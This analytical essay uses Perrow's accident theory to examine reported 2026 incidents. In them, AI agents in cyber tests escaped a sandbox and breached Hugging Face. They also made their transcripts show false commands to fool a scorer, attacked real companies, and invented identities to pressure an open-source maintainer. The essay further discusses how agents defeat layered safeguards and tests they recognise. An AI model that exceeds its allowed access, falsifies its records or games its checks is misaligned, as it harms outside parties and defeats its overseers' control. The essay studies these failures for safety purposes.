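The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent must use a known weakness in a program to retrieve a secret string, the "flag". OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the internet. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking so that it could measure the models' maximum ability. The agents could install software only from Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI hosted. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

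The two reports give this sequence, in universal time:

- 8 July: Agents reach the internet through Artifactory and begin leaving notes there for one another. Three hours after the first note on the main message board, 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages.
- 9 July: An agent with a large computing budget starts assigning work to the others.
- 10 July: One agent finds working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online and posts them on the board.
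- 11 July: Early in the morning, the same agent gets a Hugging Face server to disclose internal files. At about 4 p.m. another agent runs its own commands there, and by then hundreds have joined in.
- 12 July: Agents gain administrator-level access to several groups of servers, less than 13 hours after running the first command. Many agents stop at the same moment, about 1:30 a.m., for reasons METR could not establish.
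- 13 July: Hugging Face shuts out the rest.
- 19 July: An alert about activity in OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation, which connects the agents to the attack the next day.

About 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never found the board. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90 percent of them took part.

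### What the agents were after

According to METR, the agents worked out how the test generated flags within hours of setting up the board. They could then produce the right flag for any task, so they did not need Hugging Face to get them. But their instructions said they would fail if they used any method except exploiting the specified weakness. They had also read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. Many had tasks that nobody could solve in the specified way. They looked for a way to deceive the scorer, and hoped that private files at Hugging Face would reveal how it worked.

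OpenAI ran no such check. As METR understands it, the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

METR used an AI model to label the motives of 100 agents that joined when the attack was growing fastest. The model labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer, and 89 as interested in task solutions or records of earlier attempts. It labeled understanding the scorer as the main motive for about 60, and finding solutions or records as the main motive for about 30. OpenAI's report says more simply that the agents wanted to find the solutions and copy them. METR's account is more detailed, but its labels came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators had no time to check them carefully. The disagreement matters less than it may seem, because both motives serve the same goal of getting a passing score.

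In the transcripts, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, which contradicts an early Fortune (2026) report that the AI did not know it was hacking. One agent justified the attack with the words "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At most six agents considered alerting a person, and none did. The agents did observe a few limits. When one proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first complied.

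### The case for a normal accident

Perrow's theory explains well how the agents made contact with each other and reached the internet. Artifactory was a safety measure that let agents install software without contacting the internet themselves. But all of them shared it, so it connected agents that OpenAI wanted to keep apart. It also contained flaws unknown to its developer, which gave the agents a route to the internet. As at the Fermi reactor, a safety measure made the accident possible. This was also a common-mode failure, because one service undid the agents' separation both from each other and from the outside world.

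Training created a less obvious connection. In May, agents in training runs had started leaving notes in Artifactory, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced this kind of improvised communication. On 6 July its engineers switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory, which erased all the notes but not what the research model had learned. Two days later the model's agents were leaving notes again, using a new method.

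The test was also faulty. No model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, or 22 percent, and OpenAI reports that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. ExploitGym's developers had not intended to include impossible tasks. OpenAI blames the impossible tasks, the models' persistence and the messages that drew in other agents, a "confluence of events" close to Perrow's definition of a system accident.

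The board also tightened the coupling between agents. Suppose that 10,000 agents each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way into some outside system. About one will get in if they cannot communicate, but a shared board may let all of them use that agent's discovery. METR traces the three main breakthroughs at Hugging Face to two agents, and hundreds of others then used them.

The theory does less well on how much time people had to act. The attack was fast, but the warnings began weeks before it:

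- Around 26 May, a team inside OpenAI saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after heavy traffic from the agents had crashed Artifactory, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it. They closed that route, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

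OpenAI had more than six weeks between the first of these warnings and the break-in, including two weeks after the alert of 27 June, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island had minutes to understand what was happening. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes the company's report as an admission that it missed several warnings or failed to act on them. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not understand what the message board meant. The high reliability school would look for this sort of failure. OpenAI has since begun monitoring agents' reasoning, and it estimates that this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

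### The case for a goal-directed failure

OpenAI's repairs in early July resemble NORAD's after November 1979 because both addressed only the previous failure. The chip that failed at NORAD in June 1980 had nothing to do with the earlier false alarm and would have failed whatever NORAD did about that alarm. OpenAI's agents, unlike a faulty chip, found the next route because they were looking for one. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new copy of Artifactory failed on 6 July, and another succeeded early on 8 July.

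The agents' aim also explains why they tampered with the evidence. The light at Three Mile Island misled the operators because of how engineers had wired it, whereas OpenAI's agents worked to make their own records misleading. They developed a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran, and METR found such substitutions in about 7 percent of the transcripts. All the substitutions it found were small tests, and the agents reasoned about fooling the scorer, hardly ever about fooling people. METR warns that it could have missed subtler cases.

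The aim seems to have come partly from training. In one training task, OpenAI told an agent to make a social media post show a particular time, but gave it no control for setting it. The agent took over the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing had become more common as training went on.

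Three facts fit this description badly. First, the operators had set most of the aim themselves. They had asked for the flag, and the agents abandoned the condition on how to get it. Second, the agents were very good at breaking in but not competent otherwise. They were wrong about the scorer, and some attacked Hugging Face hoping, without evidence, that it hosted part of the test. Third, a wish to pass their own tests cannot explain why some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks. They did so because others on the board wanted the results. According to OpenAI, it had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and the habit carried over to a channel it had never approved.

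| Fact | As a normal accident | As a goal-directed failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate agents made contact** | A shared service connected them | Explains why they used the connection, not why it existed |
| **They got out again after the repairs** | Looks like a coincidence | They were searching for a way out |
| **They knew the attack was out of scope** | No explanation | A passing score mattered more |
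| **Most had impossible tasks** | The faulty test set off the rest | Explains it only if one adds the faulty test |
| **The attack was unnecessary** | They misunderstood the scorer | Hard to call competent |
| **Nobody stopped the June run** | Little, since there was time | No explanation |

Neither account is sufficient, and an organizational one explains the last row better than either. Still, I think the goal-directed reading captures something Perrow's theory misses. In the accidents Perrow describes, a hidden connection between parts does damage because nobody knows about it, whereas most of the hidden connections in these incidents were harmless until an agent searched for them and used them.

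OpenAI's later experiments also suggest that the agents' behavior mattered as much as the holes in the sandbox. When the company repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers' models use, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of up to a hundred or more. These results are preliminary and come from the company whose products they favor. Even such a reduction would not make the sandbox's flaws harmless, because if 700 attackers became seven, one of the seven might still find a way in.

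### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that in six of those runs Claude had broken into the real systems of three organizations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had reached two of the organizations, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

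Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, the machines were in fact connected to the internet. The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In four runs it attacked the real company, and each time it continued after recognizing that the system was real.
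- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", and says it saw no model pursuing a goal of its own. That seems right for the research model. It would have attacked only fictional machines if the connection had been closed, and it stopped once it identified its mistake. In Perrow's terms, this was mostly a component failure accident, because anyone could foresee that an attacker with an open connection might hit something real.

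The explanation is less complete for Opus 4.7, because the misconfiguration and the shared name explain how it reached the wrong company but not why it continued. In two of its four runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. That may have been a mistake about the situation or an excuse for finishing the task, and the public summary is too short to tell which. Mythos 5 is also a mixed case. It went to great lengths to publish its package, including trying to get money for a phone number, and Anthropic says this fell short of how it wants the model to behave. This account comes from Anthropic, which published it before METR had reviewed the transcripts.

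### The UK institute's deliberate connection

Nobody had misconfigured anything in the third case. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests what advanced models can do, deliberately gives the models open internet access and switches off some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*.

From 25 to 28 July 2026, AISI's agents made 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that in ten of those attempts, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to press the project's maintainer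 into accepting it. These efforts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm. It noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and stopped the tests.

The agents' aim explains more here than it did at Anthropic. Internet access made the actions possible, but many attempts with the same access involved no such actions, and a network setting does not cause an agent to invent a false identity. The instructions were still incomplete, because AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do online, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes in its summary of the technical report. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, AISI also describes the targets as "in practice" real, which leaves open whether the agents believed they were real.

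The rates were about 8 percent of AISI's attempts and 0.004 percent of Anthropic's runs. The difference is little help in judging which models are safer, because AISI used two particular challenges and gave every agent internet access, while Anthropic searched a huge and varied collection of runs. In all three cases, agents had been given a difficult hacking task with some of their safeguards off, and they pursued it into systems their operators had not meant them to touch. OpenAI's agents had to break out, Anthropic's found an internet connection left open by mistake, and AISI's had permission to use one. The state of the barrier affected how easily agents could reach real targets, but it cannot fully explain the incidents.

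### From a test to an armed force

The military chatbot behind the false report about a Chinese ship was far less independent than OpenAI's agents, because people decided what to do with its answers. The three incidents don't indicate how close any armed force is to using hundreds of agents that work for days without supervision.

Some features of OpenAI's test would not carry over to a weapon or a command system. The main model was a research prototype, and some agents had far larger computing budgets than OpenAI's customers can buy, and the larger budgets made those agents more likely to join the board. The agents' obsessive focus on a scorer is also specific to testing. A navy could not add a thousand drones as quickly as OpenAI can start a thousand more copies of a program, because it has to build them.

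Other features of these incidents might be more common in war than in a laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that the safeguards on their commercial products would have caught or blocked this behavior, but a military hacking unit could hardly use filters that block hacking. Its agents would probably work under conditions closer to ExploitGym's than to a customer's. Impossible tasks are also likely in war, because intelligence is often wrong and targets move. An agent that cannot carry out its orders as given would be in the same position that led OpenAI's agents to look for other ways. Its commander might also depend on the agent's own records to find out what it had done.

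Secrecy would also make an incident harder to investigate afterwards. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its own investigation, and that its evidence included the name of an OpenAI server. The companies could establish within a day that they were investigating the same event because both wanted to know what had happened and were willing to share their findings. If a rival's AI agents attacked a government's networks, that government would have little reason to share its evidence. It might correctly identify the source but wrongly conclude that someone had ordered the attack.

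## Why the theory has no place for a system with its own objective

Perrow's theory better explains how OpenAI's agents were able to reach Hugging Face than why they kept trying. Scharre's study of autonomous weapons has a similar gap, which he acknowledges in a footnote. In the main text, he writes that autonomous systems follow their programs exactly and, unlike people, cannot step outside their instructions and use common sense. In footnote 4, he adds that a future artificial general intelligence might in theory consider the wider context and adapt to new situations, but would bring "other potentially more serious challenges". For those, he refers readers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014).

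Bostrom argues that a machine far more capable than people could do enormous harm without any part breaking, by pursuing an objective its makers never meant to give it. He also describes a "treacherous turn", in which the machine cooperates while people can stop it and changes its behavior once they can't.

Scharre had good reason to set aside systems that pursue their own objectives, since the weapons he was comparing did not do this. But his definition of failure covers such systems, because he says a system fails when it no longer behaves as its operators intend. His list of causes includes malfunctions, software bugs, changing conditions, hacking and human error, but not an objective that conflicts with the operators' intentions. OpenAI's agents failed from this missing cause without being superintelligent, or even very competent outside hacking.

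### Four assumptions

Perrow did not list what his theory takes for granted, but his explanations and remedies depend on four assumptions:

- No part of the system is trying to bring about the harmful outcome.
- A fault behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching for it.
- A fault that engineers understand and repair stays repaired.
- Extra time helps the operators.

A goal-directed failure can break all four. If it does, complexity and coupling are no longer enough to judge how dangerous a system is, and Perrow's remedies may not work as he expected. That would limit the scope of his theory without making it wrong about reactors or tankers.

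### Coincidence and search

In a normal accident, several failures have to coincide. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, explain this with the Swiss cheese model, which is common in safety research. Each safeguard is a slice with holes that move over time, and an accident happens when the holes line up.

Suppose a system has three safeguards, and each has a hole on one day in 100. If the holes appear independently, all three line up on one day in a million, or about once every 2,700 years.

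Suppose an AI agent tries to get past one safeguard a day and never has to repeat one it has passed. Each takes about 100 days on average, so the agent gets past all three in about 300 days. The safeguards are as strong as before, but the agent can get past them one at a time, whereas an accident happens only if all three fail together.

An agent can cause harm even when harm is not its objective. The only objective of OpenAI's agents was a passing score, but each step of their attack put them in a better position to take the next.

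The calculation also suggests a defense. If operators reset the agent to its starting point every night, it again needs all three holes to be open on the same day. The reset has to remove everything that helps the agent continue. OpenAI did something similar when it switched to a fresh copy of its software store, but the research model kept what it had learned in training.

### What 5,000 clean tests prove

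If engineers test a system 5,000 times and it never fails, they can be fairly sure that any random fault occurs less than once in every 1,000 uses. A fault that occurred at that rate would have about a 0.7 percent chance (0.999 to the power of 5,000) of never appearing in the tests. At 95 percent confidence, the engineers can put the rate of any random fault below about 1 in 1,670.

This reasoning assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests and in use. If the system always recognizes a test and behaves well during it, its 5,000 successes set no limit on how often it would fail in use, and more tests would not change that.

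Clean tests can even raise the probability of a hidden objective slightly. Suppose the engineers initially assign an 80 percent probability to the system being safe, 15 percent to it having the random fault, and 5 percent to it having a harmful objective that it hides during tests. After 5,000 clean tests, they should assign about 0.1 percent to the random fault and 5.9 percent to the hidden objective. The tests have almost ruled out the random fault, so most of its probability moves to the other two possibilities.

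Partial recognition is less damaging. The next table assumes that the system fails once in 1,000 uses whenever it believes the situation is real, and never fails when it recognizes a test:

| Share of tests recognized | Chance that 5,000 tests are all clean |
|---|---|
| **None** | 0.7% |
| **50%** | 8% |
| **90%** | 61% |
| **99%** | 95% |
| **All** | 100% |

The engineers can still catch a system that recognizes nine tests in ten, but they need ten times as many tests to have the same chance of catching it. They also need to know how often it recognizes tests, which is hard to measure if the system has a reason to conceal that too.

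Ordinary machines can also fail in use after passing every test. Williams and Yampolskiy describe "bursting", a problem with adaptive controllers, which adjust their own settings to the equipment they run. During long quiet periods, a controller receives too little varied data to keep its settings accurate. The settings drift until the equipment suddenly starts to oscillate. The oscillation supplies better data, and the controller becomes stable again. Designers could not predict this because it happened only when the controller ran a real plant.

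The assumption about watching was therefore never quite true. But longer and more realistic tests should eventually reveal bursting, because the controller does not respond to being tested. A system that looks for signs of a test, however, may detect one from any remaining difference between the test and real use.

### Do models recognize tests?

Research published in 2025 found that leading AI models could often tell tests from ordinary use, doing much better than chance but making many mistakes. Developers also reported that models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that a situation looked like a test. In some experiments, models behaved better when they suspected a test. Showing that the suspicion caused the better behavior is harder, because the scenarios that look most artificial may also differ in other ways.

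In the incidents of 2026, models also drew wrong conclusions about tests. OpenAI's agents correctly understood that they were being tested but imagined a scorer that would check their records for cheating. Claude Mythos 5 persuaded itself that the real internet was a simulation and published a malicious software package there.

Mythos 5's mistake complicates the argument, because believing it was in a test made its behavior worse. If a model behaves badly only when it thinks nothing is real, tests will exaggerate the danger of using it, provided it can recognize real use. If it can't, as in that case, behavior that would be harmless in a test becomes a real attack. A laboratory therefore needs to know both how often a model suspects it is being tested and what it does then.

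An enemy could also tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in testing but not in use. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo on systems that generate recommendations for military decision-makers, warns about this. Such a model would defeat the same tests as a system with its own objective, even though its objective comes from the saboteur.

Testing people is useful even though they too know when they are being tested. American nuclear plants stage mock attacks using equipment similar to laser tag. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) notes that the guards know when an exercise is taking place, so it may not reveal whether they neglect their duties on an ordinary night. He still considers the exercises enormously valuable because they have exposed weaknesses that the plants then addressed. Similarly, a test that a model recognizes can reveal its abilities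 if it is trying during the test, but is poor evidence of what it will choose to do later.

### Repairs and extra time

Perrow thought that repairs often add new faults, so he never assumed that they always make a system safer. But he could assume that the old fault would not look for a way around the repair, whereas OpenAI's agents did look for one.

If a network has 20 unknown routes to a serious failure, each with a 1 percent chance a year of occurring by accident, its operators can expect an accident about every five years. Finding and closing half the routes halves the risk, to about one accident every ten years.

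Closing half the routes may protect much less against an agent that searches for them than against accidents. The agent will probably need longer, but the closures prevent harm only if it can't find any of the remaining routes in the time it has. To get the same protection, engineers would have to close nearly every route the agent could find, make searching much slower, or remove its reason to search.

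Training can remove that reason, but if developers penalize only the misbehavior they detect, it can also teach a model to avoid detection, since that can earn a high score just as behaving well can. Scoring flaws create another difficulty. If a task has a flaw worth exploiting, a program allowed to exploit it will score higher than one that isn't, and further training for high scores will push the program toward it. Williams and Yampolskiy, who describe this problem, go too far in saying that the program allowed to exploit flaws always scores higher, because some tasks have no flaw worth exploiting.

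Extra time is less useful for a similar reason. Suppose operators have a 10 percent chance each hour of noticing that something is wrong. If a stuck valve will do serious damage after ten hours, they have a 65 percent chance of noticing in time. If the damage takes 24 hours, the chance rises to 92 percent.

If we replace the valve with an agent that has a 5 percent chance each hour of achieving its objective, the operators will notice before it succeeds only about 69 percent of the time. Unlimited hours don't improve those odds, because the agent uses the extra hours too. To do better, the operators have to notice sooner or slow the agent down. With monitoring that gives them a 50 percent chance of noticing each hour, they would notice in time about 95 percent of the time.

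### Officers have objectives too

Perrow's followers can reply that his theory has never treated people as passive parts. He blamed production pressure for many accidents, and Sagan's 1993 book gave conflicts of interest even more weight. In 1962, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base deliberately bypassed launch safeguards because they wanted their missiles ready. They did not want an accidental launch, just as OpenAI's agents were not specifically trying to harm Hugging Face. In both cases, the safeguards were obstacles to another aim.

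This reply shows that accidents and goal-directed failures differ partly in degree. Even in Sagan's cases, people deliberately took steps that made an accident more likely. But a missile officer also wants to survive, keep his job and avoid starting a war, and those interests limit what he will do. An AI agent may lack any such restraint, and its developers can run thousands of copies around the clock.

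Sagan used interests mainly to explain why organizations give up slack, hide mistakes and fail to learn. His account does not include a component that keeps searching for new routes to its objective as engineers block the old ones. It could probably include one, but the remedies would have to change as well as the list of causes.

### Guards who work for the attacker

Sagan came closer to this problem in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials and experts were calling for more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan warned that extra guards could make a site less secure.

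Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* sets out Sagan's three reasons why adding guards can make a system less secure. One guard may secretly work for the attackers and disable the others' defenses, which is a common-mode failure. Guards may do less because they expect their colleagues to act, which Sagan calls social shirking. Managers may overcompensate by taking more risks because they feel better protected.

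Insiders are a serious problem in practice. Two of Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her in 1984. Sagan told Stanford News in 2017 that each American military service had suffered from a spy, a dangerous leaker or a terrorist in its ranks. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, cites a database in which guards committed 41 percent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. That figure would be more informative with an estimate of what share of the people with access were guards.

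Bunn accepted Sagan's warning but thought larger guard forces might also protect better against insiders. A site with enough guards can require two people to be present for any critical task. One traitor among five guards could decide a fight against three attackers, but one among twenty probably could not.

Bunn also showed how much Sagan's figures on shirking depended on assumptions. Sagan started with one guard who was 75 percent effective and subtracted 15 percentage points from everyone's effectiveness for each guard added, so a force of six would be useless. Bunn instead multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 for each added guard, so it never fell to zero. He argued that only data from exercises could settle which assumption was closer to reality.

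A two-person rule depends on the two people being different. If each guard has an independent 1 percent chance of working for the attackers, a force of twenty has about an 18 percent chance of including at least one traitor, but a negligible chance of consisting entirely of traitors. If training has a 1 percent chance of giving an AI model a harmful objective, there is a 1 percent chance that all twenty copies of it have that objective. In that case, there may be no loyal majority to stop them, and requiring one copy to approve another's actions would add little protection.

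Copies of a model can still behave differently, since they receive different tasks and messages. But none of the OpenAI agents that knew about the attack on Hugging Face reported it, which is a bad sign for any plan to have copies supervise one another.

In Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation of Sagan's argument, managers respond to a security gap by hiring more guards, but their ability to supervise the guards stays the same. Security improves at first, then falls before it reaches the desired level because more infiltrators get in. Managers see the decline and hire even more guards. The equations are assumptions rather than measurements, but an armed force that added agents faster than it could monitor them might face the same problem.

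Employers can also screen people for signs that they may become insider threats. Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Insider Threats* (2019) discusses behavioral indicators and programs for checking the reliability of people in nuclear command. An AI model has no finances or friends to investigate, but engineers can read its written reasoning and run it through thousands of situations, which no employer can do with a guard. Both kinds of screening work less well if the subject knows what the examiners are looking for.

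Sagan's 2004 paper is therefore the best evidence that his tradition can deal with hostile parts. In the Stanford interview, he said that insider events unlikely on any particular day become very likely over time. That describes how often insiders appear, as one would for a random fault, but does not explain how a particular insider will respond to a new lock. Bunn comes closer to addressing that response in a footnote, which says that security is harder to design than protection against natural hazards and human error because intelligent attackers may think of something the designers did not.

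### An accident without a broken part

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, offers a different way to analyze accidents. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that Perrow concentrated on accidents caused by failures, although parts can also interact dangerously when all of them work. They also distinguish reliability from safety. Employees can do their jobs very reliably and still make an organization less safe if their jobs serve a goal that conflicts with safety.

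That distinction fits OpenAI's agents. The company had trained its research model to be persistent, which is a kind of reliability, but the agents were dangerous partly because they kept trying to complete impossible tasks.

Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. People set limits on what a system may do, act to enforce them, and use feedback to keep their understanding of the system accurate. An accident can happen because a limit is missing, because an action has no effect, or because the people in charge misunderstand the system. The UK institute's agents had no explicit rules about what they must not do online, and OpenAI's incident leaders did not understand what the message board meant. Leveson's model can explain both problems without settling whether the agents had objectives of their own.

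Leveson's theory has an obvious place for a system that works well toward the wrong goal, which Perrow's theory has trouble accommodating. This is the strongest reply to the argument if the argument is meant as a criticism of accident research in general.

When a system can influence its own feedback, an analyst using Leveson's model would also have to ask which instruments the system could alter, and give the people in charge at least one that it could not. OpenAI's agents, for example, practiced making their records show one command while they ran another. Leveson has extended her method to computer security, where defenders routinely face opponents who forge data, so the method can probably handle this problem.

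### Adding AI safety to accident theory

Williams and Yampolskiy also try to fill the gap. They combine normal accident theory, high reliability theory and open systems theory, the study of how an organization depends on its surroundings. They add principles from AI safety for the particular risks of greater intelligence.

Shrivastava and colleagues reconcile Perrow's theory with high reliability theory by looking at how organizations change over time. They use high reliability theory to explain the years of safe operation and Perrow's theory to explain the accident that can end them. An organization may start with strict procedures and well-trained staff. As years pass without trouble, people find more efficient ways to work and gradually depart from the procedures, a process called practical drift. This does little harm while groups can work separately. If an emergency forces them to work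 closely together again, they discover that their habits no longer fit together, and a normal accident can follow.

Drift of this kind could happen to the people supervising AI agents, who might stop reading records that have always been harmless. But drift does not explain why an agent exploits a flaw in its scoring, so Williams and Yampolskiy turn to AI safety for an explanation. They write that designers want a useful agent, but training rewards a high score. Their framework therefore supports the argument that accident theory needs a supplement.

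They also reviewed a public database of 92 AI incidents and found malicious intent in only eight. Only two of those involved an AI that could itself be seen as a malicious agent. In one, a program in a video game exploited a bug to overpower human players. In the other, bots editing Wikipedia fought over changes on behalf of their creators. By that count, about 2 percent of the incidents resembled a goal-directed failure.

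The count is a useful reminder that most AI failures have more ordinary causes, but it is a poor guide to 2026 because reported incidents are not a representative sample and the systems of 2021 could seldom carry out long tasks by themselves. Williams and Yampolskiy wrote that AI could do harm only through power that people had put directly under its control, but OpenAI's agents have since used credentials and servers that nobody gave them.

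### How the objective got there

Another reply is that an unwanted objective is the product of an ordinary organizational failure. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, list ways a dangerous AI system might come into use, all of which would have been familiar to Perrow and Sagan. Developers may fail to recognize that the system's objectives conflict with people's, several groups may develop AI without coordinating, or competitors may neglect safety as they race one another.

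The OpenAI case supports this reply, because the company's training had rewarded out-of-bounds behavior. Better review might have caught the problem before anyone ran the hacking tests. Preventing the problem at that stage is also likely to be easier than controlling a system that already has the wrong aim.

A system's objective has different effects from a random fault, even when we can explain where the objective came from. Poor vetting may explain how a spy got a job at a weapons laboratory, but the laboratory still has to deal with someone who will look for unlocked doors. An organization needs one kind of protection to avoid hiring a spy and another to limit what a spy can do once hired.

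### Whether present systems have objectives

Some researchers deny that current AI systems have objectives of their own. Language models learn to produce likely text, and later training rewards answers that score well. On this view, an agent that breaks into a server is continuing a familiar pattern or carrying a person's instructions too far, and calling this an objective adds nothing to the explanation. Anthropic's judgment that it had seen no model pursuing its own goal is consistent with that position.

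Most of the argument does not depend on what happens inside the model. If an agent keeps trying different ways around an obstacle, the chance of failures coinciding becomes a bad measure of the danger, and repairs and extra time help less. Researchers can test for this persistence without deciding whether the agent wants anything, by closing one route and observing whether it tries another.

Concealment during tests is harder to establish, since a model might behave better in a test simply because it has learned to be cautious in that kind of scenario. To hide an objective and pursue it later, it would need an aim that lasts beyond the test. The public evidence for such aims is much weaker than the evidence for persistence within a task. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass the tests they were given, and nothing in the public reports suggests that they had a longer plan.

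Bostrom's treacherous turn therefore remains hypothetical. AI in nuclear forces is dangerous even without it, since the route to nuclear war that Slovic and Lin describe requires only fallible leaders and too much information.

### The same remedies against a different danger

Remedies designed for accidents do not all become useless against a goal-directed system, but the conditions under which they work change:

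| Remedy | Against an accident | Against a goal-directed system |
|---|---|---|
| **Slack** | Gives people time to understand and act | Helps if people notice before the system finishes |
| **Simplicity** | Removes hidden interactions | Leaves fewer routes to exploit, but does not change the objective |
| **Redundancy** | Works if the backups are independent | Fails if the backups share the objective or cooperate |
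| **Human approval** | Stops errors that the person can recognize | Fails if the system controls what the person sees |
| **Abandonment** | Removes the hazard | Removes the system from one place, but it may attack from another |

Simplicity is the remedy that holds up best. Dulac and colleagues criticize Perrow for treating redundancy as the only engineering remedy. This is slightly unfair, since he credited air traffic control with reducing complexity and coupling, but they are right that designers have many other options. Designers can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, or use plugs that fit only the correct socket. Such measures remove a route to harm altogether, whether an accident or an agent would have used it.

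Engineers can also limit damage without predicting its cause. Dulac and colleagues give the example of lifeboats, which are useful whatever sinks the ship. Against a goal-directed system, engineers would also have to keep the emergency equipment out of the system's reach. For example, they would need a shutdown switch that doesn't depend on the same network as the agent.

In the Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Leveson applies similar ideas to nuclear command. She would keep out AI and other technology that engineers cannot show to be dependable, and use as little software as possible. She also observes that only the most basic security measures, such as physically separating a critical system from other networks with an air gap, have been highly successful. OpenAI's sandbox had no such gap, because its agents could reach an internet-connected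 software store.

Leveson doubted that the Pentagon would give up attractive technology to make nuclear systems simpler. Even if it did, keeping AI out of nuclear command would not stop an agent elsewhere from attacking the command system. OpenAI's agents targeted Hugging Face even though Hugging Face had not deployed them. Giving up the technology therefore works best when combined with the separation that Leveson recommends.

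A system with its own objective affects human approval more than it affects the other remedies. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, notes that people who want a human in the loop usually imagine someone like Stanislav Petrov. He uses the false report about a Chinese ship to argue that this image is too comforting. Petrov's machine was wrong, but it was not trying to convince him. An AI adviser with its own objective could choose which evidence to show and which to leave out.

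Explanations could have the same weakness. Williams and Yampolskiy describe work by Das and colleagues on a program that explained a simulated household robot's failures in ordinary language. Its explanations were about 90 percent accurate and helped inexperienced users fix the problem. A user can learn to check explanations that look odd if the remaining errors are random. But if misleading the user serves the system's objective, the errors will occur where they serve it most, and they may look convincing.

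### One node at the top

In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, a paper for the research organization Forethought, Torges (2026) describes a danger in which accidents and goal-directed failures overlap. In a human army, each officer turns a broad order into narrower ones for the people below. Subordinates normally obey, but they can question an order that does not fit what they see, delay a reckless one, or refuse one that is clearly unlawful.

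As AI replaces these people, the force loses their independent judgment. The US Air Force is developing drones that a crewed aircraft will direct. A lead drone could later direct the others, and another machine could direct several lead drones. In the extreme case, one person at the top would command an entirely automated force.

Torges thinks hackers, insiders and misaligned AI systems could all exploit this arrangement, because controlling just a few points, which he calls nodes, would give them control of most of the force. He includes machines that make catastrophic mistakes as well as those that try to take over. It makes little difference to the people below whether a disastrous order came from a software fault, an enemy or an AI with its own objective.

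Human judgment can stop a bad order. If an obviously wrong order must pass through four officers, and each has a 20 percent chance of refusing it, the order gets through about 41 percent of the time. If three of the officers are replaced with machines that always obey, it gets through 80 percent of the time. But officers can also block good orders. If each of the four mistakenly refuses 1 percent of good orders, about 4 percent of them are blocked.

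Torges draws three kinds of safeguard from nuclear command:

- Integrity of command uses authentication and secure equipment to make sure that the force obeys only genuine orders.
- Containment limits how much of the force one node can reach, and avoids a weakness shared by all of them.
- Soundness of command checks the order itself, by requiring more than one person to approve it or by letting subordinates refuse on narrow grounds such as legality.

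Containment overlaps most clearly with accident prevention. Dividing an automated force into separate groups with different software would limit the damage from a single fault and force a hacker or an AI system to find several ways in. Authentication is more specialized. It can stop an AI system from forging an order, but it doesn't protect against a system that already has the authority to issue one, or a person who gives a genuine order because of a false warning.

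Torges expects armed forces to adopt integrity and containment fairly readily because both protect the commander's control. Commanders have less reason to accept a check on their own orders, although that is the safeguard most like the human judgment that automation removes. Such a check would also help prevent accidents, since a second person might notice that an order rests on bad information.

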